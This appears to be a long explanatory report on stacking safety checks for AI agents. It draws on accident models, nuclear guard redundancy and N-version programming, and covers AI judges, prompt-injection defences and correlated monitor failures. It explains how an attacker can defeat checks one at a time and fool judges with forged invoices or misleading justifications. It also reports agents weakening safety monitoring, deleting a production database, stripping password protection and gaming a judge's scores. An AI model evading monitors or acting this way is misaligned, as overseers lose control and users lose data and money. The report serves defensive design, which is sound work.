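Perneger surveyed people working on quality and safety in health care and analysed the answers of 85 who said they knew the model well. They saw Reason's drawing without its labels and could tick several interpretations of each part. About 64% took a hole to be a weakness in defences, but only 20% ticked "an unsafe act", although Reason counted unsafe acts among the holes. Asked how to make health care safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice. On average, 15.3 of their 23 answers matched Perneger's reading of the model, compared with 11.5 expected from guessing.

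The survey's respondents were volunteers and the questionnaire was untested. The disagreement it found among readers also doesn't show that Reason left the holes undefined. Other critics make the more practical complaint that the drawing gives investigators no method for finding slices and holes in a real organisation.

Larouzee and Le Coze reply that this looseness is useful, because engineers, managers and regulators can discuss the same drawing without first agreeing on a theory. They also quote Reason's concession that no experiment could refute the model, which "was never intended to be a scientific model on that level". This defence was called "the worst excuse possible" for an academic on *The Safety of Work*, a podcast by the safety researchers Provan and Rae.

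Designers of AI pipelines can avoid much of this dispute by defining a hole as the set of dangerous actions that a check misses, and counting those actions. The count depends on the test set, though, and someone still has to look for latent conditions to explain why the check missed them.

### Dominoes and interactions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, considers the model a new version of the domino theory that H. W. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial accidents, proposed in the 1930s. In Heinrich's theory, each event causes the next, like falling dominoes, until someone gets hurt. Leveson adds that Reason's version assumes the barriers are independent. Sidney Dekker argues that such models encourage people to check each component and overlook the system as a whole. Erik Hollnagel, who developed a rival approach, calls the model "complex linear", meaning that many conditions combine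 to cause the accident but don't feed back on one another.

These labels are still in use. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) still groups the Swiss cheese model with the domino model. Safeguard's *Pure reason* makes a related complaint, that the picture is static and can't show defences wearing away over time. Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at one of the slices, but the drawing still didn't model how defences erode.

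Hopkins, a sociologist who has written about many industrial accidents, answers that a falling domino knocks over the next one, whereas when one barrier fails, the next will normally hold. The accident wouldn't have happened if any one of the failed barriers had worked, so each failure is a necessary cause, but no single failure is sufficient. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model as systemic because it includes senior managers as well as front-line staff. They also suspect that some critics have a commercial interest in promoting rival models, which wouldn't make the criticism wrong, and they note that Reason ran a consultancy too.

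Hopkins is right about the dominoes, but concedes in a footnote that barriers often depend on each other and that the collapse of one sometimes causes the rest to collapse. Hopkins doesn't regard this as a fault in the model. That seems fair for an accident investigator, who can trace the connections afterwards. A designer who wants to predict a joint miss rate needs to know them beforehand, and the drawing can't show them. It also can't represent an escalation cascade like Claude Code's, because a slice of cheese can't let through what an earlier slice has stopped.

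### Safeguards as a source of failure

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody expects, and they are tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. A new safety device adds more parts and interactions, so it can create a new way for the system to fail while removing an old one.

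Reason accepted much of this. In the 1990 paper, Reason wrote that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who control it and, citing Perrow, suggested that complex, tightly coupled systems contain more latent failures. But Reason added that a simple system has fewer defences, so it probably takes fewer latent failures to cause an accident. By 1998 Reason was calling defence in depth "a mixed blessing".

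This identifies a drawback that a list of miss rates leaves out, though it doesn't settle whether a particular layer is worth adding. Four checks form six pairs that might interfere with each other, and seven form 21. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards behaved unexpectedly as a stack even though they only screened chat prompts. An agent pipeline that also stores old verdicts, changes its strictness during a session and lets some layers overrule others has more ways to behave unexpectedly.

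### When each guard relies on the others

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make a site less secure, for three reasons. An added guard might work with the attackers and disable the others, which Sagan treats as a common-mode error. Guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to do the work. And managers who feel better protected may take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

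To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that one guard alone is 75% effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much depends on that assumption. If an additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, the results look quite different. With n guards who each have effectiveness e and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. This formula gives the following values:

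| Guards | Subtract 15 points per extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds the multiplying versions more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think these are useless. Guards might also become more effective in larger groups. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if the force were bigger. With a larger force, a facility can require two people for any critical task, which makes a single traitor less dangerous.

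Others disagreed about how much Sagan's argument matters. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) thought redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a generic security system and found support for two of the three hypotheses. But a simulation can only show that an effect follows from its assumptions. Bunn wanted data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into real facilities.

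The people around the checks can become less careful when they know other checks exist, even though a pattern matcher works the same whether or not an AI judge comes after it. An engineer may tolerate a higher miss rate in the first stage, and a reviewer may approve an action because three automated checks have passed it. Overcompensation may be the greater danger, since a team that trusts its checks might give an agent access to production that it would otherwise have refused. These are extrapolations from guards to software teams, and a test that runs the checks without the people could easily miss such effects.

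### When engineers allow multiplication

Chemical plants and refineries do multiply failure rates, but under strict conditions. Their method, layer of protection analysis, begins with an initiating event such as a stuck valve. Analysts estimate how often it happens and how often each protection layer fails when needed:

accident frequency = event frequency × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

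If the valve sticks once every ten years and each of two layers fails one time in a hundred, the formula predicts an accident once every 100,000 years. But if both layers run on one electricity supply, which is down one time in a thousand when they have to act, they fail together at least that often, and the accident happens at least once every 10,000 years.

Under this method, a layer therefore counts only if it is independent of the initiating event and of every other layer. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists independence first among a layer's core attributes, which also include reliability, auditability, access security and the management of changes. Primatech, a firm that trains analysts, warns that people often make mistakes in deciding which safeguards qualify, and that a safeguard may qualify for one scenario but not another. *Evaluating Protection Layers That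 Are Not Independent* (2008) describes "almost" independent layers, whose components are separate except for a shared supply of air, power or cooling water.

People don't always apply this rule well. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, investigators recommended systematic assessments of the protection against overfilled tanks. Reviewers of companies' analyses found, among other problems, that the companies handled dependencies between initiating events and protection layers inconsistently.

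For an AI agent, the initiating event is a proposal to do something dangerous. Few of the checks in the PocketOS example would clearly qualify as independent of it:

- **The probe** reads the activations of the model that proposed the action. If the model has mistaken a live database for a test copy, its activations may contain no sign of danger.
- **The AI judge** may run on the agent's own model or a similar one, and often reads some of the text that misled the agent. Anthropic's decision to withhold web pages and the agent's reasoning from Claude Code's judge removes part of this dependence. A false statement in the user's own messages would still reach both.
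- **The pattern matcher** is separate code, but the agent writes the command that it reads and can word a deletion in a way that no pattern covers.
- **The human reviewer** is independent only with a separate source of information. Someone who reads the agent's account of what it wants to do will share the agent's mistake.

A permission limit enforced by the cloud provider comes closest to qualifying. It doesn't depend on what the agent believes or how it words the request, as long as the agent can't change the limit or find a token with broader permissions. But it qualifies only for actions outside the agent's permissions, so an agent whose job includes deleting old databases can still delete the wrong one.

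The checks also have to be independent, and using different suppliers doesn't ensure that, since some cases are hard for every check. AIChE's other attributes are also hard to meet. For example, when a provider updates the model behind a judge, the miss rate measured last month may no longer hold. A designer can still use a check that lacks one of these attributes, but can't multiply its miss rate by those of the other checks.

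### Layers against an intelligent opponent

Unlike a stuck valve, an attacker searches for the weak points in a plant's defences, and Bunn notes that attackers may think of a strategy that never occurred to the designers. Against an attacker, the average joint miss rate matters less than how long the attacker takes to find one dangerous action that passes every check.

A combination lock illustrates the problem. With three wheels of ten digits, a thief may have to try 1,000 combinations. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, 30 tries are enough. Stacked checks can lose their advantage in the same way. Compare three weak checks, which each miss 10% of attempts independently, with one strong check that misses 1%:

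| | Three weak checks | One strong check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random hazards that get through | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average attempts needed if the attacker must pass all the checks at once | 1,000 | 100 |
| Average attempts needed if the attacker can solve the checks one by one | 30 | 100 |

The weak checks are ten times better against random hazards but about three times worse against an attacker who can solve them separately and combine the solutions. Designers can make it harder to solve the checks separately by giving the same refusal whichever check blocked the action, but they can't assume an attacker will learn nothing.

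One strong layer is therefore better than several weak ones when the opponent is skilled enough to get past any of the weak ones with little extra effort. Someone who can defeat one ordinary virus scanner may need little more time to defeat five. A single strong layer is also easier to analyse and leaves fewer interactions that designers could overlook. For a company in PocketOS's position, a token that can't delete the production database would be a better choice than three more classifiers that try to recognise deletions.

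The argument is weaker when no layer is actually strong. A permission limit can have a flaw its designers never noticed, leaving only a second layer to stop an attack. Weak layers can also slow attackers or alert a defender, even when they don't stop the attack. They help most if someone responds to the alert before the attacker has made many more attempts.

An agent that tries another route whenever a check blocks it is also searching for a hole, even if it has no hostile intent and is only trying to finish its task. Claude Code limits how long this can go on by handing control back to the user after three blocks in a row.

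Nuclear regulators specify how strong a site's defence must be with a "design basis threat", which sets out the number and abilities of the attackers the site must be able to defeat. Mock attackers then test the site against it. Bunn points out that guards who reliably stop three well-trained attackers may not stop ten. A miss rate for an AI pipeline needs a similar specification of the attacker, including what they know about the checks and how many attempts they get.

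## Why separately built checks miss the same cases

Layers can fail together even without an attacker. Two teams might build their checks independently and still miss the same dangerous actions, because those actions are hard for anyone to recognise. Sceptics of stacking checks expect this to be the normal case. If they are right, a second check helps least with the actions the first is most likely to miss. Software engineers argued about the same problem in the 1980s, and much of the sceptics' case rests on what those engineers found.

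### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. Its advocates hoped that programmers who worked separately would make different mistakes. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of that hope in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same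 faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If they had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. With independent failures, three or more programs would have failed together less than once in the whole experiment, but they did so 704 times. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

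Programs written far apart still failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of those too. The Virginia program would have caught many of the Irvine program's failures if it had run as a second check, but the Irvine program, run second, would have caught none of the Virginia program's.

Some of the shared faults were easy to understand. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot to check for 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. The specification didn't cause either mistake. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other students' programs.

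### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the study for years. They argued that the students who wrote the study's programs had worked too casually and tested too little for the result to count against the method. They also pointed to a UCLA project in which six versions had 82 faults before acceptance, only two of them identical.

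Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that the UCLA project had counted the wrong thing, because voting fails when several versions go wrong on the same input, whether or not they contain the same fault. In their own programs, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code had often caused failures on the same input. They added that the 64-page UCLA specification had dictated many of the algorithms, which left those programs less room to differ.

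The reply gives one side of a bitter argument, but it includes a replication that is hard to dismiss. A group led by NASA's Dave Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Using extra versions did improve reliability in Knight and Leveson's experiment. They reported that a majority vote among three of their programs failed on about 40 tests in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one test in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that several versions were more reliable on average than one in every controlled experiment they knew of. They add that some of Knight and Leveson's trios were considerably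 less reliable than some of the single programs.

It is harder to say whether the improvement justifies the cost. Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have limited the conversations in which software and system engineers catch mistakes in the requirements. A company that builds a second check could also have spent the money on improving the first.

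### Why separation doesn't produce independence

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that separately built programs can fail on the same cases even when the teams have no contact. Their model applies equally well to checks.

Competent teams might build many different checks for a certain job. Let θ(x) be the share of all these possible checks that would miss a dangerous action x. The harder x is to recognise, the higher θ(x) is. A team that builds one check is in effect drawing it at random from this collection, and two teams that work separately make two independent draws.

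For any particular action x, the two checks miss independently, so the probability that both miss it is θ(x)². To get the miss rates over all dangerous actions, average over x. A single check has an average miss rate of E[θ], and the joint miss rate is the average of θ², written E[θ²]. Since the variance of θ is E[θ²] − E[θ]²,

joint miss rate = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two checks' miss rates. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every dangerous action is equally hard to recognise. If some are harder than others, two separately built checks will, on average, both miss an action at a higher rate than this product. When the first check misses an action, the action is probably a hard one, so the second check is more likely to miss it too.

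Suppose 90% of dangerous actions are easy, and a check misses each of them with probability 0.02. The other 10% are hard, and a check misses those with probability 0.82. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10%. Two checks miss together at a rate of 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%, not 1%, which corresponds to a φ of 0.64. Nearly all of the joint misses are hard cases, and further checks reduce them only slowly:

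| Separately built checks in a veto chain | Joint miss rate by multiplication | Joint miss rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.4% |

Ten checks don't quite achieve what multiplication promised for two.

Majority voting does worse. If three of these checks vote on each action, the miss rate is 9.3%, hardly better than the 10% of a single check. With five it rises to 9.6%, because most checks get the hard cases wrong and a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority on them. Similarly, in one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven versions worked best and adding more made the system worse. A team that uses several AI judges should therefore be careful about letting the majority clear an action that one of them voted to block.

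The model also applies to an agent and its judge, because a well-trained agent acts as a first check on itself by not proposing many of the actions it recognises as dangerous. The dangerous actions it still proposes by mistake are disproportionately hard to recognise. If the agent and judge both had the miss probabilities in the example, the judge would miss 68% of the dangerous actions that reached it, despite missing only 10% on a test set that included the ones the agent would never propose. Real agents and judges won't match these numbers, but a judge's miss rate on a list of obviously dangerous commands could be misleadingly low.

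Eckhardt and Lee's formula is better for explaining a joint miss rate than for predicting one. To estimate θ(x), a company would need many separately built checks, but it normally has only two or three. The formula also gives an average over all the pairs that teams might build, so a particular pair can do much better or worse.

This leaves direct measurement, which takes a lot of data when failures are rare. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a system must handle about 4,600 demands without failing before we can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for life-critical software, which must fail extremely rarely, no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently.

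### When the methods differ

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams draw from the same collection of possible checks. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If the teams use different methods, A and B, an action can be hard for one and easy for the other. Each method then has its own miss probability for each action, and

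joint miss rate = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. Suppose A and B each miss 10% of dangerous actions, as before, but tend to miss different ones. A misses disguised commands with probability 0.82, and B misses ordinary commands aimed at the wrong database with the same probability. Each of these groups makes up 10% of dangerous actions, and each check misses all other dangerous actions with probability 0.02. Together they miss 0.36% of dangerous actions, less than the 1% they would miss if their failures were independent.

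This is the best theoretical argument for mixing rules, probes and judges, but it shows only what is possible. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues consider contrived. Even when the correlation is positive, mixing two equally good methods still tends to beat using one of them twice, because two methods rarely find exactly the same cases difficult.

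A second check built by a different method may have low correlation with the first, but it is useful only if it also catches a good share of what the first one missed. A check that misses 90% of dangerous actions at random is completely uncorrelated with the first check in the example, yet the two together would miss 9%. Replacing it with a check built by the same method as the first would lower that to 6.8%.

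Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the theory beyond software, to systems whose components become more or less likely to fail as operating conditions change. For example, two identical pumps may break down together in a heatwave even though neither affects the other.

### Failures with a common cause

Reliability engineers usually allow for such failures with a number called the beta factor. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, and it is perhaps the most common approach across industries. β is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables the other components too. For two checks that each miss a share p of dangerous actions, the joint miss rate is roughly

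((1 − β)p)² + βp

The first term covers separate failures and the second covers shared ones. If p is 10% and β is 5%, the joint miss rate is 1.4%, not far above the 1% from multiplying the two checks' miss rates. But if p is only 0.1%, the same β makes the joint miss rate about 50 times the product. Shared causes therefore matter more as the individual checks improve. Adding a third check doesn't reduce the second term, because in this model a common cause disables every check at once.

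Engineers rarely have enough data to measure β, so they often estimate it with a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has 37 questions on topics such as separation, diversity and staff training, and gives a β between 0.5% and 10%. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and the scores look arbitrary. These values are also based on equipment such as sensors and valves, and would probably be much too low for AI judges. In the example with easy and hard actions, β would have to be about 66% to produce the joint miss rate of 6.8%.

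The list of shared causes to look for may be more useful than the number. Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is the common property that exposes several components to the root cause. Their coupling factors include the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. For checks on an agent, one could add the same underlying model, the same description of the action and the same list of known threats. For example, if a provider's update makes a model more permissive, the update is the root cause, and the shared model is the coupling factor for every judge that runs on it.

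The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) states that most recent risk studies of nuclear plants had found that common-cause failures contributed significantly to the chance of core damage. Analysts generally treat fully diverse components as safe from such failures, but the agency advises care when different components contain identical parts. Similarly, two guardrail products from different companies could fail together if both call the same language model.

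### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have many coupling factors. Developers train them on overlapping text, with similar methods, and sometimes on other models' outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers.

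That finding suggests that buying judges from two companies may not be enough. However, the 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A judge that can only allow or block can miss a dangerous action only by allowing it, so the relevant measure for two such judges is how often they are wrong about the same action.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap after adjusting for accuracy. It found that mistakes were becoming more similar as models grew more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. If this bias carries over to judging agents' actions, a judge would be most lenient towards an agent built on a similar model, and such pairings are common.

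Neither of these studies tested checks on agent actions, but Yang more recently did. Pairs of AI judges missed the same dangerous actions far more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Shared difficulty of the kind Eckhardt and Lee describe accounted for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the correlation, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and defined a miss. Yang cautions against attributing the rest to a shared mechanism. The sceptics can therefore point to a real correlation between judges, but its cause and the best remedy remain uncertain.

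Asking the same model again is the least promising remedy. If a model nearly always gives the same verdict on the same action, θ(x) is close to 0 or 1 for every action, and a second run catches almost nothing that the first one missed. The same concern applies to programs written by language models. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that these models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, and that people have started generating many from a single specification. Versions written by one model may well share more faults than the versions Knight and Leveson's students wrote.

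### Seven alignment techniques, seven ways to fail

The philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai ask the same question about the methods that developers use to make models safe in the first place. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

- developers are unwilling to accept the cost of safety, such as lower performance
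- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems collude with each other
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing one
- models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways

| Technique | How it works | Failure conditions that apply |
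|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People's ratings steer the model's training | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI model's ratings do the same | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust the model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
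| Scientist AI | The model explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the result | 2 |

The first three techniques, which are the easiest to add to current training, share five failure conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is highly risky. Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. Only dangerous generalisation clearly defeats both, and it applies to every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai suggest that researchers should often favour a technique with unusual failure conditions over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

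The comparison consists of reasoned judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai describe it as exploratory. Some of the judgements are unsettled. For example, their table marks neither deception nor collusion as a failure condition for iterated amplification, but they warn in the text that it may be prone to both. A failure condition is only a situation in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Two techniques could have the same five conditions and still fail in different cases, so a count of shared conditions can't be converted into φ.

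Dung and Mai mostly compare ways of training models. They leave out runtime monitoring, which they consider a promising addition, so their results don't directly describe a pipeline of checks. The results are still relevant to choosing an AI judge. If a developer trained both the agent and the judge with human or AI feedback, the same flaw in that training could lead the agent to propose a dangerous action and the judge to approve it.

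## The case for fixed rules and separate sources of evidence

If an agent and its judge can share a flaw, a second judge that reads the same text may share it too. Some researchers would therefore put less effort into adding checks and more into choosing what kind of check can stop an action and what evidence it reads. Persuasive text has no effect on code that compares two account numbers. A check that reads a record the agent never saw won't repeat the agent's mistakes in reading other sources.

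The kind of check can matter a lot. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) review a 2023 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging toy blocks. When GPT-4 also judged the plans, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. A symbolic validator, a program that works through each plan and applies the rules of the task, accepts none of them, because an invalid plan is one that breaks those rules. GPT-4 is an old model and was judging its own plans, so a current judge would probably do much better. But the validator would be just as reliable if a far worse model wrote the plans. Samani and Atkeson add that a filter can block only the violations its model of the system can predict.

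### Three systems that enforce limits in code

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent restrict an agent's tool calls regardless of the model's output. They mainly guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other text that the agent will read.

CaMeL and FIDES both use two language models. One plans the agent's actions, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), this arrangement keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

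In CaMeL, the plan is a program in a restricted version of Python. Suppose the program finds a colleague's latest email, extracts a phone number and saves it in the address book. Instructions hidden in the email could corrupt the phone number, but they couldn't add a step that sends the address book to a stranger, because the program is written before the separate model reads the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL also checks individual tool calls according to where their data came from, but that even restricted Python has features, such as dynamic typing, that make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

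*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label, so a summary of ten emails is untrusted if any one of them is.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one of them contains instructions to forward a private message to an outside address. Once that email enters the planning model's context, the whole context counts as untrusted, and a policy written in code blocks anything from being sent to outsiders, whether or not the model recognized the attack.

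An agent that lost these permissions after opening one email wouldn't be much use, so FIDES can store untrusted results in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents. If the planning model needs a fact from the text, the separate model can supply it in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer, which leaves little room for a planted instruction.

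Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted attacks. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. Its variables also helped it complete 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner under policy enforcement, or 16% more with a stronger model. The protection depended on the policy checks, because when they switched the checks off, attacks got through in every planner they tested, including FIDES.

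Labels might not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, since nobody is known to have planted anything. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misread a user's intentions even when all its data is trusted.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) would have had a better chance of stopping the deletion, because its rules cover the call itself. Its policies list which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. If the policy for the staging task had allowed deletions only on the staging volume, Progent would have blocked a deletion aimed at any other volume.

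Writing such a policy for every task would be tedious, so Progent has a language model draft one from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. An attacker could try to trick this model into loosening the policy. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposal with the current policy. A proposal takes effect automatically if it allows nothing that the current policy forbids. Any expansion needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another set of tests, ASB, that share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

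These guarantees depend on the quality of the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and that Progent covers tool calls but not harmful text in the agent's answers. It also warns that planted text may loosen the policy during an update. The solver exposes such an attempt, but someone still has to refuse it. Progent can approve every expansion automatically, which would remove this protection.

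### Which verdict wins

Most pipelines combine rules with AI judges, so their designers have to decide what happens when the two disagree. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, answers that "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse." If M is 1 when the mechanical checks pass a proposal and 0 when they reject it, and T is the same for the judge, the system accepts the proposal only if

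M × T = 1

When M is 0, the judge's verdict has no effect. This is a veto chain with two members, and Wahi runs the mechanical checks first to avoid running the judge unnecessarily. ElephantBroker's floor, which later checks can raise but never lower, follows the same principle.

Wahi developed the principle while running systems that rewrite their own prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. In an early prototype, an optimiser was supposed to improve an AI judge that rated software from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, so the surrounding code filled in a 3 for everything. Human ratings happened to average close to 3, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system adopted the broken prompt.

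Fixed code made the decisive mistakes here, although Wahi presents the case as a reason not to trust a judge's score. The code filled in the missing ratings and then promoted the prompt because the error had fallen. A rule that rejected any answer without ratings would have prevented the promotion. Letting rules override a judge helps only if someone has written the right rule.

A mistaken rule is also harder to correct under this principle. If a rule blocks all database deletions, a judge can't release the harmless ones in a test environment. Designers can keep such rules narrow or send the blocked actions to a person, but any remaining false alarms still interrupt the agent's work. Wahi's evidence comes from operating these systems, not from a controlled comparison, so it doesn't measure how much work they interrupt.

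The principle also assumes that the agent can't change the rules. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. In Wahi's later design, the model that drafts changes has no tools and can't apply the changes itself. The component that applies them can act only after the mechanical checks and the judge have both approved.

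### What rules leave to a judge

Rules can catch only what someone has written down. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much rules miss. It tested 13 language models as coding agents on 716 tasks each in sandboxed software projects, for a total of 9,308 runs. Some projects contained planted instructions, while others contained only a tempting shortcut or a warning that the agent had to notice for itself.

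After each run, rules searched the record for harmful commands, harmful tool calls and dangerous changes to the project. An AI judge could add a finding of harm but couldn't remove one a rule had made. Of the 6,015 runs classed as harmful, the rules identified 4,198 (69.8%) and the judge identified the other 1,817. The judge's findings included cases where the agent advised the user to do something dangerous, or caused harm through a series of steps that each looked harmless.

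In one task, a user asked the agent to free disk space by clearing one project's old files. The agent could use a slower tool that moved only that project's files, or a quick one that deleted the cache shared by all projects. A rule could catch the quick tool by name because Hu and colleagues had designed the task and knew which tool was harmful.

That advantage probably makes 69.8% too high an estimate for rules on a live agent, especially since a live check has to decide before the action changes anything. The 6,015 runs also exclude any that both the rules and the judge missed, so the figure isn't a catch rate. Hu and colleagues had people review 360 of the runs that involved the judge, and the reviewers agreed with 350 of its labels. In one of the disputed runs, an agent removed password protection from a database in what looked like a production system, and neither the rules nor the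 judge flagged it.

Hu and colleagues counted a run as caught by the judge only when no rule had caught it, so their split between rule and judge catches doesn't show whether rules and judges tend to miss the same actions. Yang measured that directly.

### Two ways to fool a judge

This position calls for both fixed rules and separate sources of evidence. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) describes an October 2026 test of separate evidence, using an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. Accountants have long compared an invoice with the purchase order and the delivery receipt before paying it. Designers of AI checks rarely do anything similar, and only one of the designs Zanolini reviewed gave different judges different sources of evidence.

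The study used twelve AI judges, which Zanolini calls monitors. They ran on four small open-weight models: Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma. Each model judged every payment three times, once with the invoice email, once with the vendor's record in the company's accounting system and once with the vendor's online portal. All twelve judges also received the user's request, the proposed payment and the agent's free-text justification.

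An attacker might want a judge to approve a fraudulent payment or block a correct one. A forged invoice can produce a false approval, but only from the four judges that read the invoice. A misleading note in the justification reaches all twelve judges and might persuade some of them to block a correct payment. A company needs to withstand both attacks, since false approvals lose money and false blocks stop suppliers from getting paid.

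Zanolini borrows a tool from distributed computing, the study of systems whose parts must work together even when some of them fail. Instead of estimating how often each judge is wrong, one lists the groups of judges that could be wrong together. The classical theory uses one list for every kind of failure. Zanolini uses two:

- The **fraud list** contains each group that a single attack can fool into approving a fraud.
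- The **blocking list** contains each group that a single attack can fool into blocking a correct payment.

With only one list, a judge that could block a payment because of a note would also be counted as one that could approve a fraud because of it. This can make a set of judges seem unworkable when it isn't.

### When a safe and usable rule exists

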